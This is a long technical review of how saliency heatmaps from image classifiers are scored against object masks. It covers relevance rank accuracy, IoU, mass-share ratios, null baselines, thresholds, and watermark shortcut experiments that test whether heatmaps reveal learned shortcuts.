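*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses relevance rank accuracy to test whether larger networks have better-localised heatmaps. Cedro and Chlebus trained or fine-tuned 11 networks (five ResNets, four DenseNets and two vision transformers) with 7 to 303 million parameters. Four of the networks, including both transformers, started from pretrained weights. The three tasks were to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and to classify photographs of pets. They trained every network three times with different random seeds and applied five attribution methods to 200 test images each time.

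Their other score, dual-polarity precision, is new. It averages the share of positive saliency that falls on the object and the share of negative saliency that falls on the background. The reasoning is that evidence for "cat" should be on the cat and evidence against it should be elsewhere.

The study compares networks of different sizes within three families, using three datasets, five attribution methods and two scores, for a total of 90 tests. In 48 of them, the difference was not statistically significant. In the other 42, the largest network came top 11 times (26%), and a smaller one matched or beat it 31 times. If size had no effect on the ranking, the largest network would be expected to come top in a quarter of the tests among four ResNets, a third among three DenseNets and half between two transformers, so 26% is at the bottom of the range expected by chance. Pretraining had no consistent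 effect either. Of 30 significant differences, the pretrained network did better in 15 and the one trained from scratch did better in 15.

The effects were mostly negligible or small. The significance tests treat 600 explanations as separate observations, although they come from only three trained copies of each network, so small differences look more certain than they are. This doesn't weaken the main result that there was no consistent improvement with network size, at least up to 303 million parameters.

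The scores themselves are harder to interpret because the score expected by chance depends on the size of the mask, which differs greatly between the datasets. In the table, the ranges for relevance rank accuracy cover all networks and methods, and those for dual-polarity precision cover only Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Rank accuracy by chance | Rank accuracy observed | Dual-polarity, uniform map | Dual-polarity, Grad-CAM |
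|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 | 0.09 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.15 | 0.16–0.23 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

The pet photographs have the highest scores, but some of those scores are no better than a random ordering would get. The best pneumothorax score, 0.033, is more than twice its chance level, compared with about one and a half times chance for the best pet score. Cedro and Chlebus observe that the pneumothorax classifiers did reasonably well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.77 to 0.87, even though the classifiers' heatmaps scored close to zero. They suggest that the classifiers may rely on something outside the annotated region. That is possible, but they also acknowledge that when the mask covers 1.4% of the image, almost any map that is slightly misplaced or blurred scores low.

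Grad-CAM produces no negative saliency, so one of the two shares in dual-polarity precision is zero and the score is half the mass share. Cedro and Chlebus give 0 as the baseline for methods without negative saliency and describe Grad-CAM's results on the pets as clearly above it. But a uniform positive map scores p/2, or 0.15 on the pets, and Grad-CAM barely exceeds that on several networks.

For methods with positive and negative scores, the results cluster around 0.5, which Cedro and Chlebus treat as the level of random allocation. A map can also score 0.5 when all its saliency is on the object. If the object has +5 and −5 and the background has nothing, the positive share is 1 and the negative share is 0, which average to 0.5. Moving both values to the background reverses the shares and leaves the average unchanged. Gradient maps typically mix positive and negative pixels closely together,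 so their scores give almost no information about location.

### Overlap after a threshold

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Moayeri and colleagues used it to check hand-drawn masks. To compute IoU for a heatmap, the program first marks every pixel above a threshold as "on", which discards all differences between pixels on the same side of the threshold. Common thresholds are a fixed fraction of the map's maximum, a percentile, and a value chosen by Otsu's method, which splits the pixel values into the two most distinct groups.

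A grid of 16 cells is enough to make these scores disagree. The object fills 4 cells and the background 12.

| Heatmap | Object cells | Background cells |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 2 in all twelve |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 8 in one, 0 in the other eleven |

Only heatmap A scores a hit in the pointing game, because its highest cell is on the object and B's is not. B has the higher mass share, at 18 out of 26 (69%) against 22 out of 46 (48%) for A. B also has the higher IoU. Thresholding at half the maximum keeps only the cell with 10 in A, which gives an IoU of 1/4, while in B it keeps three object cells and one background cell, which gives 3/5.

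Lowering the threshold to 30% of the maximum reverses that result. A now marks exactly the four object cells, so its IoU is 1, while B's stays at 3/5. A also scores higher on relevance rank accuracy (1 to 0.75) and area under the ROC curve (1 to 0.80). A ranks every object cell above every background cell but spreads a lot of faint saliency over the background, while B's background is clean except for one cell with high saliency.

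Even with an agreed threshold, it isn't obvious what IoU a good heatmap should reach. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues used radiologists' performance as the benchmark. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality to provide the reference masks, and a separate group outlined them again. The study scored the second group and seven attribution methods against those masks, using both IoU and the pointing game. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps were better localised when the classifier was more confident.

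The human score shows that the outlines are reproducible enough for a higher IoU to be possible. But the radiologists were trying to outline the abnormality, while the classifiers were trained only to detect it, so the gap doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the heatmaps and how much from the classifiers' use of other evidence.

### A correct heatmap on the beak

Suppose two species of gull differ only in the beak, and a classifier tells them apart by the beak alone. A correct heatmap would put all its saliency there. If the beak makes up 5% of the bird's area, that map scores a hit in the pointing game and has a mass share of 100%, but its IoU with the bird is only 0.05. A map spread evenly over the whole bird would have an IoU of 1, so ranking attribution methods by IoU would favor it, even though it wrongly gives the tail the same importance as the beak.

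The ranking scores do little better. If the bird covers 20% of the image and ties are broken at random, the beak map has a relevance rank accuracy of about 0.23, where chance is 0.20, and an area under the ROC curve of 0.525, where chance is 0.5. Both scores are low because the map leaves the rest of the bird tied with the background.

Somani and Prasad (2025) discuss the same problem in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a workshop paper on segmentation. Researchers in their field train segmentation models using a classifier's heatmaps as rough substitutes for hand-drawn masks. A heatmap confined to the beak or belly is bad for that purpose, because the model has to learn the outline of the whole bird. Somani and Prasad distinguish this incompleteness from unfaithfulness, and describe a map that highlights only a bird's belly as faithful to the classifier. A low overlap with the mask doesn't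 rule out that the map is faithful, but overlap can't establish that it is.

IoU combines two numbers that can be reported separately. Coverage is the fraction of the object that the marked region covers, and spill is the fraction of the marked region that lies outside the object. The gull map has 5% coverage and no spill, while a map that marks only the branches has no coverage and 100% spill. Both have a low IoU, but only the second suggests that the classifier uses the background.

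Somani and Prasad applied several attribution methods to one ResNet-50 classifier. Grad-CAM covered 50–60% of the object on VOC photographs, while LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by hiding parts of the image, often had a spill of 30% or more. Grad-CAM and LIME also highlighted different regions, with an IoU that was often below 0.4. Since the classifier was the same, these differences come from the methods.

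The paper also gives Grad-CAM an IoU of 0.70 on VOC, which is higher than its coverage. IoU can't exceed coverage for the same mask and threshold, because the union is at least as large as the object, so the two figures must come from different masks or thresholds. Another problem is that the masks for coverage and spill came from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. SAM2 needs points to indicate what to segment, and the paper takes such points from heatmaps. If a heatmap on a branch prompts SAM2 to outline the branch, the heatmap can get high coverage and low spill for the wrong object.

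Somani and Prasad combined several heatmaps and gave the result to SAM2, which produced masks with a mean IoU of 78.4% on VOC, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on hand-drawn masks. They attribute this largely to SAM2's ability to correct and extend poor cues. A high overlap after such correction is evidence about the segmentation model, but it is weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

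### Comparing heatmaps without a threshold

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, removed the threshold and also compared heatmaps with each other. Their score first divides each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. For two maps with values aᵢ and bᵢ, it is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ ((aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2)²

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap, and one of the two maps can be an object mask. On the 16-cell grid, heatmap A scores 0.82 and heatmap B scores 0.81, so this score barely distinguishes two heatmaps that the other measures separate clearly.

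An uninformative map still scores above zero. If the object covers a fraction p of the image, a uniform map scores 4p / (1 + 3p), which is 0.31 for 10% and 0.57 for 25%. The same formula, with f in place of p, applies to a map spread evenly over a fraction f of the object. A map of only the gull's beak would score 0.17, which is higher than its IoU but still low for a correct map.

Serianni and colleagues first tested the score on Waterbirds, where they could set how often the background matched the bird. They trained 20 networks at each setting. As the share of matching training images rose from 50% to 100%, the mean score against the bird's mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but the first is 42% and the second 74%. The score correctly falls as the networks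 become more biased, but its value is less informative. If the bird covers 15% of the image, a uniform map scores 0.41, about the same as the most biased networks.

They then turned to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair", "wearing lipstick" and "male". For the 17 labels with a matching mask of part of the face, the mask score was not strongly related to accuracy on the worst group. So the agreement on Waterbirds, where the researchers had built in a single shortcut, did not carry over to real photographs.

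They also compared the heatmap for each of the 40 labels with the "male" heatmap for the same photograph. The scores ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick, and were generally higher for labels whose predictions correlated more strongly with "male". The lipstick heatmaps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which is consistent with the network partly inferring lipstick from gender.

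Eyeglasses did not fit the pattern. Their score was 0.86, although the correlation between the two predictions was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the network used different features in the same place, and trained separate "male" classifiers on photographs with and without glasses. The heat was around the eyes in photographs without glasses but moved to the mouth in those with glasses, presumably because the glasses hid the features the network would otherwise have used. They concluded that the score was high because the two sets of features were in the same place, and they list this as a limitation of the method.

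The same limitation affects Serianni and colleagues' most striking result. Blond hair and wavy hair correlated about equally with "male", but blond hair had the higher heatmap score, 0.72 against 0.65. When they weakened the correlation in the training data, the wavy-hair score fell and the blond-hair score stayed the same. They infer that some unlabelled feature connects blond hair with "male". The blond-hair classifier may also be using different features in the same part of the face, as the eyeglasses classifier did, but they did not repeat the eyeglasses test for hair.

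## What a ratio threshold can establish

Judging whether a network's r of 3.4 or mass share of 60% is high enough requires a threshold, a word researchers use for three different things. A pixel cut turns a heatmap into a marked region by keeping the pixels above some value. An image cut is used to label one photograph as driven by the object or by the background. A model cut is the standard for judging whether a network, or its handling of one class, is acceptable.

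### Pixel cuts, image cuts and model cuts

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) lists the pixel cutoffs used by six methods that locate objects using networks trained only on image labels. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, keeps every pixel whose value is at least 0.2 of the map's maximum. CutMix uses 0.15, SPG's cutoff came from a grid search, and Hide-and-Seek's came from "observing a few qualitative results".

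Even the same threshold can keep different pixels, depending on how the map is normalized. Some papers divide the map by its maximum, while others subtract the minimum first. If a map's values run from 0.3 to 1, a threshold of 0.2 keeps the whole image under the first convention but only pixels with an original value of at least 0.44 under the second. The CutMix paper describes the first convention, but its code uses the second.

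*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* argues against any fixed pixel cut because the best value depends heavily on the data and the network's architecture. It reports each method's box accuracy at its best cut. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that finding this cut requires the true boxes, which are unavailable in the setting the task is meant to simulate, so the reported accuracy is too high. Automatic rules such as Otsu's method make it too low. Neither r nor the mass share needs a pixel cut, so this dispute affects them only if someone binarises the map first.

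Image cuts are common in the same field. A photograph usually counts as a success if the predicted box and the true box have an IoU of at least 0.5, and the 2020 protocol averages the results for thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This labels the photograph by whether the method found the object, not by whether the object drove the prediction. The obvious image cuts for labeling what drove the prediction are r = 1 and a mass share of 50%, but they can disagree. A mass share of 50% corresponds to an r of 9 for an object covering 10% of the image and 0.67 for one covering 60%. If a distant bird covers 10% of the image and has an r of 5, the prediction is object-driven by the r cut and background-driven by the mass-share cut.

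Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, came close to proposing a cutoff for judging a model. They ran an object detector on each photograph, calculated the share of Grad-CAM saliency inside each detected box, and kept the highest share. They then averaged these shares over each class to measure fit. They wrote that a higher average gives more confidence that the network has learned the object and not the background.

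They first tried this on a ResNet50 retrained to recognise nine classes. Eight classes had average shares of 59% to 85%, and snowboards had 28%. In the snowboard pictures, the heat was on the sky. They judged the snowboard class defective and the other eight satisfactory, so their threshold lies somewhere between 28% and 59%, although they never name a value. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the network classified 82% of the snowboards correctly. A high share did not guarantee that the network could recognise the object, since camels, one of the satisfactory classes, had a share of 74% but an accuracy of only 23%.

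The measure doesn't correct for area either. If the boxes cover 8% of a typical snowboard picture and 60% of a typical dog picture, the shares of 28% for snowboards and 85% for dogs correspond to ratios of about 4.5 and 3.8, so the "defective" class would have the higher r. The evidence about the sky came from looking at the pictures.

Szandała and Maciejewski then scored every ImageNet class on a standard VGG-11 network, using about 50 photographs of each. Many of the lowest scores were false alarms. Valleys scored 8% and alps 1%, because an object detector draws no box around a landscape, or draws one around a hiker. After inspecting the lowest classes by hand, they singled out the black-and-gold garden spider, which scored 11% and whose heatmaps highlighted the web. The network classified a picture of a web as a web and a deer's head as a hartebeest, but when they merged the two, it classified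 the result as a garden spider. This is better evidence than the 11% score, although it is a single image. Since the network did not classify the web alone as a spider, it may have been responding to a web with something on it.

### Why r = 1 is seldom the right comparison

An r above 1 does not by itself show that the network responds more strongly to the object than to the background. A uniform map has an r of 1, but real heatmaps are almost never uniform, and photographers tend to put objects near the middle of the frame. Any map that is brighter in the middle will therefore have an r above 1 on most images, whatever the network has learned.

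Suppose an object fills the central 4 by 4 block of a 10 by 10 pixel image, and a map made without any model is 1 on the central 6 by 6 block and 0 elsewhere. The map's mean is 1 on the object and 20/84 on the background, because 20 of the 84 background pixels fall within the larger block. The ratio is therefore 84/20, or 4.2. This is higher than any ratio Xu and colleagues measured before they changed the training, though the figures aren't directly comparable because their birds vary in size and position. If the object were in a corner instead, only 4 of its pixels would fall within the 6 by 6 block, and the same map would have a ratio of 0.66.

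*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for a smoother version of this map, a centred Gaussian blob on a grid of M by M pixels:

C(i, j) = exp(−[(i − (M − 1)/2)² + (j − (M − 1)/2)²] / 2σ²)

The paper uses M = 224 and a blob width σ of M/4. The choice of σ doesn't affect scores that use only the order of the pixels, because every centred blob ranks them the same way. But r depends heavily on σ, so a single blob is not an adequate baseline for it. If a central square object covers 16% of the image, r is about 1.4 when σ is half the image's width, 3.0 when it is a quarter and 20 when it is an eighth.

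Simple baselines like these have done well against attribution methods. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compared a centred rectangle covering half the image with methods for locating objects in ImageNet, and the rectangle beat two of the earlier methods.

Medical images have a similar problem, because an abnormality tends to appear in the same part of the body. For chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) averaged all the masks in the training and validation sets and used the result as the heatmap for every test image. This average mask had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.142. Of the eight attribution methods tested, only one did significantly better, at 0.224. Three, including Grad-CAM, did not differ significantly from the average mask, and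 four, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, were significantly worse. A network trained directly on the masks reached 0.404, so the images contained enough information for a much higher score.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) shows why a mass share needs a baseline. The paper tested attribution methods on 300 video clips with boxes around hands and objects. Integrated Gradients put 64% of its positive saliency inside the boxes, but a random map put 49% there. The paper's own method did best, at 86%. The paper reports no mass share for a centred map, which would probably have been harder to beat than the random one. In the pointing game on the same clips, Integrated Gradients and the centred map both scored 70%, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 66%, and the random map scored 44%.

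### Calibrating a score

To calibrate a ratio threshold, one can score a range of null maps, which carry no information about the trained model, on the same photographs and masks. Their scores are the values to expect when the model contributes nothing.

1. Fix the attribution method, its settings, the treatment of negative values, the masks and the way of averaging over images before looking at any results. Each of these can change the score, so choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a favourable combination.
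2. Score centred blobs of several widths. The average of the network's own heatmaps is another useful null, because it has a realistic spread but is the same for every photograph.
3. Run an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, on each photograph. Shrink and enlarge its output in the same way as the heatmaps. A detailed bird against a smooth sky will get a high r from this filter without any network.
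4. Give the network random weights and compute its heatmaps again, with several random seeds. This keeps the architecture and the attribution method but removes everything the network learned.
5. Score each heatmap against masks from other images. Repeat this with different pairings and average the results.
6. Report the observed score beside the scores of all these nulls, with intervals that cover both the choice of images and the training run.

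Moving the masks has a precedent in eye-movement research. *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018) describes a benchmark for predictions of where people look. One of its controls uses the places where people looked in a different, randomly chosen image as the prediction. The benchmark repeats this five times for each image and averages the results.

The 10 by 10 example shows what moving the masks can detect. Suppose the object is in the centre of one photograph and in a corner of another. Network A's map is a 6 by 6 block that contains the object in each photograph, while Network B's map is always the central 6 by 6 block. The table gives r for both photographs, first with the correct masks and then with the masks swapped.

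| Network | r, correct masks | r, swapped masks |
|---|---|---|
| A: block follows the object | 4.2 and 4.2 | 0.66 and 1.75 |
| B: block always central | 4.2 and 0.66 | 0.66 and 4.2 |

Swapping the masks lowers A's geometric mean from 4.2 to 1.07. B's stays at 1.66, because its maps are unrelated to where the object is. This control needs photographs in which the object's position varies, because the swap would have changed nothing for either network if both objects had been in the centre. The control also can't rule out an edge filter, whose output follows the object too.

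The random-weight step requires scoring the heatmaps produced with random weights. Trędowicz and colleagues randomised the weights of their video networks and found almost no correlation between the new maps and the old ones. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but two uncorrelated maps can still have the same mass share.

They also found a bias that neither a centred blob nor an edge filter would reproduce. In their networks, the first frame of a clip is the last one processed before the output. With one network, Layer-CAM scored the first frame highest in 89% of one dataset's clips, where chance is 1 in 16. To test whether the videos' content was responsible, they computed heatmaps for clips of pure noise. For MambaLRP, a relevance-propagation method, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was still −0.72. The equivalent test for image classifiers would be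 to compute heatmaps for noise images and score them against real masks.

Their test for this bias also shows how to derive a threshold from a null hypothesis. Chance is 6.25%, and with 300 clips the standard error is √(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 300), or 1.4 percentage points. They set the threshold two standard errors above chance, at about 9%. A method that scores above 9% favours the first frame more often than random choice would explain. The threshold has a clear meaning because the null hypothesis is clearly defined, but it applies only to first frames, this number of clips and this clip length.

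Intervals around a score can be too narrow if related images are treated as independent. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heatmaps from detectors of AI-edited pictures, using 368 masks of the regions that editing tools had been asked to change. Several pictures could share a scene, and treating each scene as one unit widened the intervals by 4.8% to 63.7%, depending on the method and the score. The masks were also inexact, which adding more images would not correct. For the median picture, 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region.

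Scoring more photographs doesn't reveal how much the score varies between training runs either. If a researcher trains one network and scores 50,000 images, the interval describes only that network. To show that one training method gives a higher r than another, the researcher needs to train several networks with each method and treat each network as one observation.

### The same agents under four attribution methods

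Researchers have to settle on an attribution method before calibrating a threshold because the choice of method can decide the result. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to play video games from rewards. In a game, a program can automatically label every ball, paddle and score display. The researchers computed saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, added it up over each object, and tracked the totals during training.

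One check applied four attribution methods to agents trained on three versions of Pong, with 50 agents per version. Layer-wise relevance propagation put most of its relevance on the objects. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method that blurs a small area around one pixel at a time each put over 60% of its saliency on the background. A threshold requiring at least 50% of saliency on the objects would therefore pass these agents under layer-wise relevance propagation and fail them under the other three methods.

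Beylier and colleagues write that this result validates their choice of layer-wise relevance propagation. That would require already knowing that a correct map of these agents has most of its saliency on the objects, but the map is supposed to show how much the agents rely on the objects. Any later finding that agents attend to objects would also be partly due to choosing the method with the highest object share.

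Blur is another possible explanation for the gap. The perturbation method weights its blur by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, then squares the change in the network's activations, which narrows the spread to about 3.5 pixels. If an agent used only a ball 4 pixels wide, only about 18% of the saliency would fall on the ball. Some saliency off the ball may also be correct. The plain gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a pixel, and brightening an empty pixel in the ball's path might well affect an agent that tracks a bright ball, so saliency there need not be an error.

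The four methods also explained slightly different things. For layer-wise relevance propagation, Beylier and colleagues weighted each neuron in the last hidden layer by its relevance to the agent's output. For the other three, they explained the activity of that layer as a whole, including neurons that may hardly affect the agent's choice of action. Some of the background saliency could come from those neurons.

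A method can put 60% of its saliency on the background and still highlight the objects, because balls, paddles and scores take up little of the screen. If they cover 5% of it and hold 35% of the saliency, r is about 10.

Beylier and colleagues also give two reasons for using layer-wise relevance propagation that don't depend on the object share. It takes less computation than perturbation, and it typically produces sharper maps than gradients do. Sharpness is useful when small objects are close together. In Pong, the other three methods put more saliency on the agent's score display than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest this saliency could have spilled over from the paddle when it was near the top of the screen. This is plausible, but the agents could also have used the score display, in which case layer-wise relevance propagation missed it. Hiding the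 display would help settle the question.

Their stronger support comes from comparisons between agents, which changed much less with the choice of method than the saliency levels did. In the game Breakout, all four methods showed a strong preference for the bricks in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN. The exact shares varied, and SmoothGrad gave the bricks more saliency than the other methods did for agents trained with A2C and PPO. In Pong, all four methods agreed on which of two balls received more saliency in each version of the game.

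Comparisons across different scenes are less reliable, even with the same attribution method. Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball and found substantially more relevance on it before the agent had learned anything. They acknowledge that part of such a difference comes from the attribution method. Their main analyses avoid this by using the same game frames throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

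### What a threshold can support

A calibrated score can support a comparison when the attribution method, masks and dataset are the same throughout. If several networks trained with a new procedure have a higher r than several trained without it, and the null maps don't account for the difference, the procedure has changed where the saliency falls. This doesn't establish that the procedure has changed what the networks rely on, since sharper maps alone can raise r.

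An image cut is useful for choosing photographs to inspect, and it can be set by the time available. A reviewer who can look at 500 photographs out of 10,000 can take the lowest 5%. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds. The photographs above the cut are the greater risk because nobody looks at them, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of those. Szandała and Maciejewski found the garden spider case by inspecting photographs, after using a low class average to decide where to look.

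Certifying a model with a ratio threshold requires showing that the score separates networks that rely on the background from those that don't. This means testing it on networks whose reliance is already known from experiments that change the background. Such a test would also measure how often the threshold wrongly passes or fails a network. These error rates are not known for any of the thresholds discussed here.

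Even a validated model cut would apply only to the kind of data used to validate it. *Hierarchical Dynamic Masks for Visual Explanation of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that its maps put 58% of their saliency on the birds in CUB but only 33% on the marked regions in photographs of the retina, and presents both as good results. A pass mark of 50% would accept the bird maps and reject the retina maps, yet if the birds cover 20% of their images and the marked regions 8% of theirs, r is about 5.5 in both cases. A cut on r would not transfer either, because object position and background detail change the scores of the null maps, so each new dataset needs its own calibration.

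### Training for a higher ratio

If a high ratio is good, it seems natural to train for it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several ways of using masks during training. One of them, GradMask, adds a penalty for gradients outside the mask to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × ‖(1 − M) × ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x‖₂

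Here M is the mask, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the network's outputs for the two classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, uses a similar penalty. Both penalties directly reduce the denominator of r for a gradient map. Viviano and colleagues' own method, ActDiff, instead shuffles the background pixels and penalises the resulting change in the network's internal representation of the image.

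The first experiment used synthetic images containing one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also revealed the answer. In the validation images, the corners were reversed, so a network relying on the box would get every answer wrong, as the ordinary network did. The mask-based methods moved the saliency away from the box and improved the results, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across the networks, better overlap between heatmap and mask went with better performance on the reversed images.

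In one control that did not fit this pattern, Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on images with shuffled backgrounds, so it could not learn what the box meant. It did well on the reversed images, but its Integrated Gradients maps still showed saliency on the box. Using those maps to reject models could have ruled out a network that had learned the right task.

They then used chest X-rays in which the disease correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the X-ray. They changed this correlation between the training and test images, and trained ten networks with each method. Training with masks improved performance on the test images, and the size of the improvement depended on how much the correlation had changed. But unlike in the synthetic images, there was no strong relationship between how well a network's heatmaps matched the masks and how well it performed.

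Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, if one hospital's images were slightly darker, the lungs would be darker as well as the area around them, so no mask could exclude the difference. Alternatively, the heatmaps may not have shown what had changed in the networks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

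A network could also satisfy a gradient penalty by making its response to the branches flat around each training image, while still depending on the branches being there. This is possible because the gradient can be 0 for an input that affects the output, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' toy network. The network's gradient maps would then have a high r. ActDiff is less exposed to this problem because it makes a large change to the background and penalises the effect, although only for the kind of change used in training. Once the loss has included r or something close to it, a high r mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. Checking for reliance on the background then requires a measurement that was not part of the training, such as the change in output when the bird appears against a new background.

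## Does the heatmap show what the model learned?

Interpreting a high ratio assumes, first, that the heatmap shows what drives the model's output. One way to test this is to train networks that rely on different features and see whether their heatmaps differ accordingly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs.

They chose watermarks because of a well-known success for heatmaps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars and found high relevance on a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. The heatmap seemed to expose a shortcut, but we can conclude that only if we know what it would have looked like had the watermark not been a shortcut.

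### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a pale translucent watermark, consisting of a logo and some text, appears near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appears on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version has no watermarks. For each version, they trained a small convolutional network from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data, then tested every network on all three kinds of image. The table gives the mean area under the ROC curve.

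| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks scored highest when the watermark helped predict the animal and fell to 0.79 when it didn't, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

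Clark and colleagues compared the heatmaps by making a watermarked copy of every clean test photograph and applying five attribution methods to both versions. The methods were deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, a close relative of it called Gradient SHAP, and two rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took absolute values and divided the mean saliency on the watermark's pixels by the mean for the whole image. This is the m / p measure from earlier, with the watermark in place of the object. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a score of 2 means it holds 24% of the saliency, which corresponds to an r of 2.3.

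If the heatmaps reflected what the networks had learned, the confounded networks should have scored much higher than the others. They should also have scored high on the clean copies, because the watermark was always in the same place, and for them an empty spot there was as informative about the animal as a watermark.

Neither happened. On the clean copies, the mean scores were between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of training. On the watermarked copies, they were closer to 2 for every kind of training. The table gives the averages over cats and dogs for the watermarked copies.

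| Training images | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training, so someone using this score to find the networks with the shortcut would have picked the wrong ones. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% of the variance in the score for deconvolution and up to 67% for LRP-ε. Among the networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative or balanced explained 2% to 3% of the variance. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

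Clark and colleagues also scored two maps made without a network. One was the output of a Laplace filter, which marks edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours. The other was the photograph itself, with the pixel values used as saliency. On the watermarked copies, the edge filter scored 1.7 and the photograph 1.4. The balanced networks' heatmaps therefore gave the watermark about as much weight as an edge filter did.

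The high scores of the no-watermark networks may not be errors. These networks' performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. This suggests the unfamiliar watermark pushed their output towards "cat". If so, their output depended on the watermark even though they had never learned to use it. The heatmaps would then correctly show what affected the output, and would be misleading only as evidence of a learned shortcut.

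Comparing the confounded networks with the balanced ones mostly avoids this problem. Removing the link between watermark and animal lowered the performance of the confounded networks by 0.13 and barely affected the balanced ones, yet the two groups' mean scores differed by only 0.1 to 0.3. A more direct comparison would also have measured how much adding the watermark to a given photograph changed each network's output, but Clark and colleagues report only the performance on whole test sets.

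### Reversing the colours and changing the lightness

The watermark brightens an area and adds sharp edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. This gave the watermark's pixels low values instead of high ones, but kept the edges equally strong and preserved all the information in the pictures. Networks trained on the reversed pictures performed about as well as before, and the confounded ones again fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced images.

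With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding a watermark now lowered the score under all three kinds of training. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the score for the confounded and balanced networks and made no visible difference for the no-watermark networks. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, it still raised the score. So for three of the five methods, storing the same colours as different numbers was enough to switch the heatmaps of networks that had learned the shortcut from highlighting the watermark to de-emphasizing it. Clark and colleagues conclude that most of these methods respond more to raw pixel values than to edges.

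The ratios for the two layer-wise relevance propagation rules moved in opposite directions. A paper that reports a ratio for the method without stating the rule and the colour scale therefore omits choices that could reverse its result.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of the whole picture instead of one part. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and converted each one from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on the confounded version again learned the shortcut, and their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced test images.

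The score this time was the absolute saliency of the lightness channel divided by the average for the three channels. In the confounded version, darkness was as informative as brightness, so if the heatmaps reflected information, the score should have been high for both brightened and darkened photographs. With four of the five methods, it rose for the brightened ones and fell for the darkened ones, whichever images the network had trained on.

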